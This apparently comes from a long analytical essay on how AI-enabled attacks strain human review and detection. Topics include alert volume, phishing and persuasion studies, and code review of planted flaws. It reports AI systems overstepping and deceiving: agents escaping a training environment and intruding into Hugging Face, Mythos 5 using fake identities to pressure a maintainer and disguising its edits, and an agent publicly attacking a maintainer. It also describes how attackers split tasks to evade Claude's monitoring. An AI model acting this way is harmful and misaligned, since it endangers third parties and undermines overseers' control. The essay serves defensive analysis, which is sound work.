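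The three times measure different things, and the first includes attacks run by people, so the table can't show how much faster AI is. But all three are too short for a detector that reports once a day, or for a policy of waiting for stronger evidence.

The FBI therefore advises organisations to let software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have people review the activity afterwards. This is sensible against fast attackers, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. In the example with a million events, an automatic response to every alarm would interrupt about 1,000 harmless activities for every 10 attacks it stopped. Automatic containment is easier to justify when the alarm is rarely wrong or the action is easy to reverse, such as making a user log in again.

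Unusual speed can be a sign of an AI-run attack. The FBI lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the use of credentials the attacker has only just found among the common signs. A detector can look for these without knowing which flaw the attacker used. An attacker who slows down to avoid detection loses some of the advantage of using AI. But speed may become a less useful signal because companies are also giving legitimate work to AI agents, which are fast too.

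### How defenders noticed AI-run intrusions

In September 2025, Anthropic was the first to notice an AI-run espionage campaign that used its model Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

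To get past Anthropic's monitoring, the attackers posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and their software divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. This imitation worked well enough for them to launch the campaign. But it is much harder to make thousands of requests in a row look ordinary than one, and the sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, eventually exposed them.

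Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. It gives no start date, so the delay before detection is unknown, but it was probably at least several days because Claude kept track of operations over sessions spanning multiple days. Anthropic does not mention any victim that had noticed the intrusion on its own.

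A company that runs a model can see one customer's activity against many targets, while each target sees only the activity aimed at it. Attackers can avoid this monitoring by running an open model on their own machines, which leaves detection to the victims.

Hugging Face detected the breach of its systems by connecting several signals, none of which revealed the attack on its own. It uses a language model to separate the signals that matter from the daily noise. Combining signals is one way to deal with the base-rate problem. If a second check keeps 99% of real alarms and discards 99% of false ones, and the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example fall to 10. Hugging Face hasn't published its own rates, so we know from this case that the approach can work, but not how often it does.

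Detection still came late. The agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to a passage from the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions, dated between July 9 and July 13. Over a weekend, the agent collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests part of the delay came from getting an alert to a person, which a better detection model would not have fixed.

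The agent came from OpenAI, which had been training an experimental model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the models behind the intrusion resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. They were not working for a spy trying to stay hidden for months, so the case is weak evidence about how well the same detection would work against a patient, careful attacker.

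OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a presentation by the company. Agents in a training environment first gained indirect internet access on May 26 by attacking an internal software service, and a month later they exploited a zero-day in it. On July 4, 39 days after their first success, the agents overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI then revoked the compromised credentials and fixed the flaw, but the actions that Hugging Face later recovered began only five days after that. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs.

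OpenAI's own investigation later led it to ask for some of its credentials to be revoked. Willison recounts that OpenAI learned only then that its agents were responsible for the breach, because the credentials had already stopped working after the agents used them in the attack.

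## Human review and volume

A team of reviewers can decide only a limited number of cases a day, so an attacker who sends enough items or sets off enough alerts can get past the reviewers without fooling any of them.

### Attention as a fixed budget

Suppose a team can check 400 items a day and spots 80% of the bad ones it checks. Normally 400 items arrive each day, so the team catches 80% of all bad items. Then the number arriving triples to 1,200 a day.

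If 1,200 items arrive and the team can check only a random 400, each bad item has a one-in-three chance of being checked. Reviewers spot 80% of the bad items they check, so the catch rate falls to about 27%, even though they are as skilled as before. More generally, if N items arrive, and the team can check C of them and spots a share q of the bad ones it checks, the catch rate is q × C/N. With 4,000 items, it would be 8%. Better reviewers wouldn't help much, since even perfect ones would catch only 33% of the bad items among 1,200.

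If the team instead checks everything in order of arrival, it still catches 80%, but the backlog grows by 800 items a day. After five days, 4,000 items are waiting, and a new one has to wait ten days. This delay mostly hurts honest colleagues when the item is a code change that nobody can use until someone approves it, but when the item is an intrusion alert, the attack continues while the alert waits. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which one operator pointed a few hundred AI agents at print-management servers. On the morning of its launch, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, too quickly for even a reviewer with an empty queue to stop them. They eventually broke into 395 organisations in 48 countries.

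The team could also check all 1,200 items and spend a third of the usual time on each, say two minutes instead of six. If every minute has the same chance of exposing a bad item, reviewers will catch about 42% of the bad items this way, more than if they checked a random third of all items for the full six minutes. But if they need the first two minutes to understand an item, they will catch nothing.

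### Long watches and rare targets

These calculations assume reviewers are always equally good. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such experiments are brief, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An analyst working through a queue of alerts is more like the radiologist, so Mackworth's result applies best to people who watch a live display.

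People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which also reports the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Security analysts often work at the lower rate, as in the earlier example where about 1% of a detector's alarms were real.

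People seem more likely to miss a target when that particular kind of target is rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a mobile game about airport security with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If this carries over to computer security, reviewers who see plenty of ordinary phishing could still be poor at noticing an unusual attack.

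Sawyer and Hancock tested the effect with email. Each participant handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and the attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. They inferred that people get worse at spotting attacks as automatic filters remove more of them, and called this a "prevalence paradox". The evidence is thin, though. Kaspersky, a security company, notes that the study had only 33 participants, all students, and at the 1% rate each would have seen just three attacks.

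The right remedy depends on why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% target prevalence in 60 people. They attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. In some tasks, people also miss targets because they get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly.

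The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to remove it through seven changes to the task, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only change that raised detection of rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This change also raised false alarms.

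*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports more success from scattering known targets through the task and giving feedback on them. The benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared among the known targets. Companies do something similar when they send their staff fake phishing emails, and this result suggests that the emails will help mainly with the kinds of attack the company thought to imitate.

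A flood of harmless items therefore leaves some items unchecked and makes the bad ones rarer among those that reviewers do check. The first effect usually does more damage. At 1,200 items, the extra volume alone lowered the team's catch rate from 80% to 27%. If rarity also lowered the team's skill from 80% to 70%, the catch rate would fall further, to 23%.

### Alerts that nobody reads

Many organisations run a security operations centre, a team that monitors their systems and handles alerts. Most of the alerts are false, and analysts can become so used to this that they stop taking alerts seriously, a problem known as alert fatigue.

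For a 2023 report, the security company Vectra AI surveyed 2,000 analysts. Their teams received about 4,500 alerts a day on average, and the analysts said they couldn't deal with about two-thirds of them, the same share as in the example above. These figures are the analysts' own estimates, collected by a company that sells a remedy, and they predate most attacks by AI agents. Analysts don't skip alerts at random, so they probably miss less than two-thirds of the real attacks. But the survey suggests that many teams had no spare attention even before AI increased the volume.

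### Bug reports and exploits that don't work

The open-source project curl, a software library in which Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, used to pay outsiders to report security flaws. The Stack reports that this bug bounty uncovered about 87 confirmed flaws and cost over $100,000. Then AI made plausible reports easy to write. In January 2026, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would end. By then, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*, curl had received seven reports in sixteen hours and 20 since the start of the year.

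Those are small numbers, but someone who knows the code has to investigate each report. At three hours apiece, the seven reports would have taken 21 hours. An attacker may therefore need very few items to exhaust reviewers, as long as each one takes a long time to disprove.

LWN, a news site about open-source software, lists the milder measures Stenberg had tried. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some extent. Even if a ban on all AI-assisted reports had been enforceable, it would have excluded good ones. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections.

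The senders wanted money or recognition and were not trying to harm curl. The case is therefore good evidence that volume can overwhelm expert reviewers, but weaker evidence about the remedy, because ending the payments removes the motive of someone hoping for a reward but does not deter someone who sends junk to keep a real report from getting attention.

Real findings can pile up as well. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for securing software with Mythos Preview. By mid-2026, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from the program, but only 126 had been published in the public catalogue of flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Possible reasons include a shortage of people to check and fix the findings, duplicates, false alarms, and flaws whose details stay private until a fix is ready.

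Two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, became public in October 2026, and some of the non-working exploits that Markovic described targeted them. Ten hours after the announcement, Taylor (2026) wrote in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that thousands of supposed exploits were already on the code-sharing site GitHub and that none worked against a standard installation. In some cases, the AI model had added a severe flaw to the test server and then "exploited" that. Taylor can't have run thousands of programs in ten hours, so the claim that none worked probably rests on a sample.

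Broken exploits waste time and can also weaken detection. Engineers often write new signatures by studying published exploits, and *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025) warns that fake exploits create dangerous blind spots. A signature written from an exploit that doesn't work may fail to match one that does, while the company believes it is protected.

Defenders could not safely ignore the whole pile either. Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit the PHP flaws reached Amazon's decoy servers four days before the public announcement, and that working attacks followed within three days.

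### Twice as many code changes

The most detailed evidence on how reviewers cope with extra volume comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

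| Measure | Before | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1× | 2.0× |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, as if each reviewer had a nearly fixed amount of attention to give. Based on the total volume and the shares in the table, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

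The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects don't lead to a revert and that the company may have labelled mainly safer changes as AI-written.

For honest mistakes, this company seems to have managed with much less human review, at least in the short run. Automatic reviewers took over some of the work, and in most human reviews, the reviewers had probably been finding little that would have led to a revert.

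The revert rate provides almost no evidence about deliberate attacks. Developers revert a change when they notice that it causes trouble, and an attacker who hides a backdoor tries to make sure that everything else works. An unnoticed backdoor would not change the revert rate. Even backdoors that developers noticed would be hard to see in the data. If one pull request in 10,000 were malicious and developers reverted every one, the share of pull requests reverted would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points.

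The fall in written comments is more relevant. Suppose that reviewers who examine a change closely enough to comment would spot a malicious one 80% of the time, that silent approvals catch none, and that reviewers choose at random which changes to examine closely. The catch rate would have fallen from about 31% to 17%. Reviewers who concentrate on risky changes would do better, and the AI reviewers might catch some attacks, though He and colleagues did not test this. The 80% may be too high, because reviewers can miss a well-hidden flaw even when they have plenty of time.

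### Protecting reviewers' time

The usual reply to the argument from volume is that nobody has to review items at random or accept everything that arrives.

With automatic triage, software ranks the items and people check the most suspicious ones. If the ranking puts 90% of the bad items in the top third, the team in the example catches 72% of them instead of 27%. Bad items are also 2.7 times as common among the items people check as in the full set, which should reduce the rare-target effect. But human review then depends on the software, which has all the weaknesses of other classifiers. If the attacker learns to make bad items look ordinary to it, the catch rate falls back to 27%, and if the software reliably ranks them last, the catch rate falls to zero.

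Evidence from code review is not very encouraging so far. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found that developers who used AI for reviewing still had trouble with review volume, though heavy volume may have led them to use AI. While 79% used it to understand pull requests, only 13% used it to decide which ones deserved their attention.

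Triage works better when software can test an item instead of judging how it looks. A team can run a supposed exploit on its own clean server and discard it if nothing happens. This filters out convincing fakes, however many arrive, including those that worked only because the AI had altered the original test server. It doesn't help against a large number of real flaws, and many items, such as a request to change a supplier's bank details, can't be tested this way.

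Limiting submissions per sender is simple, but an attacker can get around the limit by using many accounts. If each account may submit three items a day, an attacker needs 267 accounts to send the 800 extra items. A limit on total submissions protects the reviewers, but the attacker's items then take places from honest ones. If 400 honest and 800 junk items compete at random for 400 places, two-thirds of the honest items go unreviewed on average.

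Senders could be required to pay a deposit with each report, refunded only if the report is genuine. Curl's average payment was roughly $1,150, so a sender with a 1% chance of success could expect about $11.50 per report, at almost no cost. A $12 deposit would turn that into a small loss, and using more accounts wouldn't reduce the deposit per report. But an attacker with a lot to gain from distracting the reviewers may be willing to pay, some honest people won't, and someone still has to decide which senders get their money back.

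Sender reputation gives priority to people with a good record. The Node.js project, which maintains software for running JavaScript on servers, set a minimum reputation for reporting flaws. HeroDevs, a company that supports open-source software, says the minimum helped but not enough, and that the project is now exploring triage with simple rules followed by a language model. New accounts can't meet a reputation minimum, but an attacker can build up an account's reputation by doing useful work with it. AI makes this easier, since models can now find real flaws and write good code.

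An attacker with many convincing identities defeats some of these measures and not others:

| Measure | Many new accounts | Many accounts with a good record |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per sender | Fails | Fails |
| Limit on the total | Protects reviewers but crowds out honest senders | Same |
| Deposit per item | Holds, up to what the attacker will pay | Same |
| Minimum reputation | Holds, but also excludes honest newcomers | Fails |
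| Triage by content | Depends on disguise, not on identity | Same, unless a good record lowers suspicion |

Limits, deposits and reputation work only when there is a sender, so they don't help a security operations centre with its alerts. An intruder sets those off by acting inside the network, often through real employees' accounts. The centre can improve its triage, let software respond by itself or hire more analysts. Hiring keeps up only while the volume grows slowly. The team in the example would have to triple in size to check 1,200 items a day, and triple again if the attacker tripled the number of items again.

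## Human review, persuasion and impersonation

An attacker who can't exhaust the reviewers can try to fool one of them. The target is someone who can approve something, such as a clerk who pays invoices, a help-desk worker who resets passwords, or a maintainer who decides which changes go into an open-source project. A single wrong approval can be enough, because it makes the attacker's next steps look legitimate to the other layers of defense.

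### False identities and bad arguments

Impersonation means using a false identity. If an accounts clerk gets an email that seems to come from the finance director and asks for a routine payment, the only thing wrong with the request is that the director didn't send it.

Persuasion means making a convincing case for a bad action. A real employee of a software supplier could argue that a firm should switch off a security setting, and confirming the employee's identity would not help the firm's clerk judge whether to do it.

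Most fraud combines persuasion and impersonation, but they call for different defenses. Confirming the sender's identity stops an impersonator, but it doesn't help a reviewer recognize a bad argument.

### The cues that reviewers used

People used to recognise many phishing emails by poor grammar, awkward phrasing or ignorance of local customs. In its February 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers using language models to remove these cues. The models can match the professional tone of the target's organisation and write naturally in a language the attacker speaks badly.

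Suppose 2% of a clerk's emails are phishing, and 60% of phishing emails are clumsily written, compared with 5% of honest ones. Then about 20% of clumsy emails are phishing, and less than 1% of well-written ones. If attackers start writing as well as everyone else, both figures become 2%. A clerk who still finds good writing reassuring will underestimate the risk of a well-written email by more than half.

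Google also describes "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation with the victim before the attacker sends anything harmful. APT42, a group working for the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that the target would respond to. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to research defense companies, job roles and salaries. Long exchanges weaken another old warning sign, the unexpected request from a stranger, because the victim is already familiar with the sender when the request comes.

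The report shows what attackers asked Gemini to do, but not how many victims believed the result. Google said at the time that it hadn't seen government-backed groups gain any breakthrough capability.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured success directly in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their tool collected public information about each participant and wrote a personalised email. The 101 participants were split into four groups:

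| Email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Personalised by human experts | 54% |
| Personalised by AI alone | 54% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, each of the higher rates could easily be off by almost 20 percentage points. The trial is good evidence that AI-personalised emails beat generic ones, but it is too small to show that AI equalled the experts. Clicking is also only a step towards typing a password or approving a payment.

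Heiding and Lermen (2025) later sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for them. The trial did not compare these with emails written by people, and the much lower rate may be due to differences in the emails or participants.

Both trials used volunteers, so they are weak evidence about trained staff at work. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system through ten simulated campaigns over eight months. Trained employees failed only 1.7% less often than untrained ones. The choice of message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update an email password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. An attacker whose model can predict well what a particular workforce will open could therefore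 gain much more than the staff gain from training.

### Recognising synthetic voices, faces and text

An impersonator can also use a synthetic voice or face. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 62%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was about 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. Training and other aids raised overall accuracy to about 65%.

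In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The first result may matter more for a help desk, because it measures whether a voice sounds like the right person.

People in these experiments mostly judged strangers, while a clerk knows how the finance director talks and what the director would ask for. But the participants knew that some items were fake, which a clerk usually has no reason to suspect. Synthetic media has also improved since most of these studies.

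A 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup shows how a fake video call can overcome suspicion. An employee in Hong Kong doubted an email that asked for a secret transaction and tried to check the request on a video call. The attackers had arranged the call, and the apparent chief financial officer and other colleagues on it were all synthetic. The employee then transferred about $25 million.

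### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from politics and charity. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with nearly 7,000 people on the receiving end. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. Other participants had a neutral chat, which gives the baseline for these results:

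| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The human experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI models.

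The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

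In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested, and Grok was the least.

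### From an opinion to an approval

None of these experiments asked a trained reviewer to approve something harmful. Participants lost nothing by changing their opinion about a policy and very little by donating part of a £1 bonus, but a reviewer who approves a bad payment could lose their job. Reviewers also have rules to follow, can look things up, and can refuse.

An approval is a yes-or-no decision, so the effect of a persuasive argument depends on how close the reviewer already is to saying yes. Suppose reviewers' willingness to approve a particular bad request follows a bell curve on a scale from 0 to 100, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, and that a reviewer approves at 70 or above. If persuasion shifts the whole curve by the amounts in the experiments, the results are:

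| Who argues for the request | One reviewer approves | At least one of ten approves |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% | 21% |
| An elite debater | 6% | 44% |
| An unrestricted AI model | 9% | 61% |

The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that ten reviewers decide independently on similar requests. They still show why a firm with careful reviewers remains at risk even if most of them would refuse, since an attacker who can approach many people needs only one to agree.

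The donation experiment also measured a yes-or-no decision, whether to give anything, and on that AI beat the canvassers by only 6 percentage points. Much of its lead came from larger gifts by people who did give, but a reviewer approving or rejecting a code change has no amount to choose. So "three times as effective" overstates what the result implies for approvals.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report several findings that should worry anyone who relies on reviewers' judgement:

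- Knowledge gave little protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.
- People could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had lied (a correlation of 0.05).
- The effect lasts long enough for an attacker. Five to ten months later it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which matters a great deal in an election campaign and not at all once a payment has gone through.

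A waiting period before large approvals might let some of the effect wear off, but the study didn't measure opinions after a day or a week, so its results don't show how long the wait should be.

Impersonation and persuasion can also conflict. A model impersonating a busy finance director has to write short messages at human speed, because a real director wouldn't send 300 words of well-organised facts within a second. In the experiments, writing this way removed the model's lead over coached debaters and made it seem more human. An AI impersonator may therefore be about as persuasive as a very good human debater, while also having the director's authority. Hackenburg and colleagues studied only strangers, and note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective.

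### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026, an AI model tried to talk a real reviewer into approving malicious code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated networks, where each had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to test the limits of what the models could do.

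In 10 of 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers, and it used several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

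The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert, and there was no technical barrier as a backup.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible within the rules, but the model sometimes acted this way with correct instructions too.

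Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same basic facts, counting nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. It notes that the company's generally available models have the safeguards AISI had disabled. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

It is less clear whether the model took the situation for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Newer Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's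 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this. The messages would have read the same to the maintainer whether or not the model thought it was being tested.

One refusal is very little evidence of how often reviewers would resist, since an attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing on its first attempt. The attempt was also hasty, since all the activity took place between July 25 and July 28.

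People have succeeded with a slower version of this tactic. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the project's overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and added a backdoor in early 2024. An engineer discovered it by chance after noticing that logins had become half a second slower. These accounts served much the same purpose as Mythos 5's fake accounts, but they backed a contributor who had built up more than two years of goodwill. Software can sustain that kind of patient effort more easily than a person can.

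An attacker can also pressure a reviewer without arguing or impersonating anyone. Anthropic (2026) cites a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal.

### Checks that do not depend on the message

The most reliable defenses against impersonation don't depend on a person judging whether a message is convincing. A hardware login key, for example, is a small device that holds a separate secret for each website where its owner registers it. At login, the browser gives the key the site's web address, and the key responds only for that address. Even a perfect copy of the login page at a different address gets nothing that works on the real site, even if the owner is fooled.

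In a 2019 study, *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking*, Google measured the share of account takeover attempts that different login checks stopped:

| Check | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Unlike the hardware key, the first two checks get weaker as the attacker puts in more effort, because a clever attacker can persuade a person to pass on a code or tap a prompt. People carried out these attacks before modern language models existed, but the key's protection doesn't depend on how well the attacker writes.

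A real attack in 2022 had a similar result. Attackers sent fake login pages to employees of two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, and got into Twilio's systems. Three Cloudflare employees typed in their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in because the company required hardware keys.

A key protects only the login, so the usual check for a payment or a change of bank details is to call the person back on a number the firm already has on file. However convincing the voice on the original call was, the attacker would also have to control the real person's phone. At Arup, a call to the finance chief's known number would probably have ended the fraud.

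The evidence for calling back is weaker than the evidence for hardware keys and consists mostly of individual cases. In 2024, a Ferrari executive received calls from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. The executive asked the caller which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A private question like this gives weaker protection than calling back, because an attacker who has read the victim's email may know the answer.

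These checks also fail if staff can skip them. An attacker can get around hardware keys, for example, if the help desk can replace a lost one without verifying the caller. In a lawsuit filed in 2025, the cleaning-products company Clorox alleged that its outsourced help desk had given an attacker passwords on request, without verifying who was calling. The contractor disputes Clorox's account of its responsibilities.

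Identity checks would have done little for the maintainer in the AISI case. Open-source projects accept work from strangers, so there is no phone number on file to call, and a made-up contributor isn't pretending to be anybody the maintainer knows. The project could remove the effect of the fake supporters by requiring approval from a second maintainer who hasn't seen the discussion, but both maintainers would still have to judge the code itself.

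## Human review of subtly flawed work

An honest, competent reviewer who is under no pressure and has all the time the review needs can still miss a deliberate flaw in a contributor's code, because hiding a flaw and finding one are very different tasks.

### The author's advantage

The argument for this has four premises:

1. The author chooses where to put the flaw, and can pick the place where a reviewer is least likely to notice it.
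2. The reviewer doesn't know where the flaw is, or whether there is one, and so has to check everything.
3. A flaw can lie in the way that sound parts work together, so checking each part separately isn't enough.
4. An author who is abler than the reviewer can build a flaw that the reviewer wouldn't understand even while looking straight at it.

If all four claims are true, giving reviewers more time helps less as authors improve. Some of the claims have much better evidence than others.

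### Known flaws in code review experiments

Two online experiments measured how often programmers notice a planted security flaw. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software practitioners, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the code contained SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets a user's input become part of a database command. For the other 66, the code failed to reject negative numbers, an omission users could exploit. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code had a security flaw and let those who had missed it look again.

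In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed 160 lines of code with two flaws. The program wrote passwords into an error log and scrambled stored passwords with an outdated method. A control group of 33 did an ordinary review, while the other 117 knew from the start to look for security problems.

| Planted flaw | Found in an ordinary review | Found after a prompt to look for security flaws |
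|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 81% |
| Negative numbers | 21% | 32% |
| Password in the error log | 3% | 46% |
| Outdated scrambling method | 21% | 62% |

The prompt made a large difference and takes almost no effort. Adding a security checklist made no further measurable difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code. Even with the prompt, between a fifth and two-thirds of reviewers missed each flaw, though the code fit on a few screens.

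In the 2021 experiment, 45% of all participants found their flaw in the first review. An attacker who could choose between the two flaws would choose the one involving negative numbers, which had a 21% chance of being found. The rate at which reviewers catch honest mistakes therefore overstates how well review protects against an attacker who chooses where to hide a flaw.

Reviewers also rarely catch every flaw. In an earlier experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known flaws. None of them found all seven, and an attacker needs reviewers to miss only one. The more experienced developers weren't necessarily better at finding them.

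The experiments may understate how many flaws a real team would catch, because the participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, while a real team knows its own software. The participants weren't simply careless, since about half of those in 2021 found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted. But the experiments overstate how well reviewers would catch flaws that an attacker had disguised, because nobody had tried to hide these ones.

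Code review is still worth doing. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that review reduces security bugs. They also report that OWASP, which publishes security guidance, considers review "probably the single-most effective technique" for finding such bugs early.

### Whether more time would help

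In the 2022 experiment, people who took longer were significantly more likely to find the password in the log, but not significantly more likely to find the outdated scrambling method. The participants' own explanations fit this. Among those whom the researchers had told only to look for security problems, without a checklist, the most common reason for missing the password was that they had overlooked it. The most common reason for missing the outdated method was that they didn't know enough. Extra time can cure an oversight, but it does little for a reviewer who has never learned that a method is unsafe. (People chose how long to spend, so the careful ones may simply have taken longer.)

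This gives only some indirect support to the premise about a more capable author, because neither experiment tested a very capable author against a weaker reviewer. Two security engineers who tried the 2022 task also found both flaws, so whether a flaw is too hard to understand depends on the reviewer.

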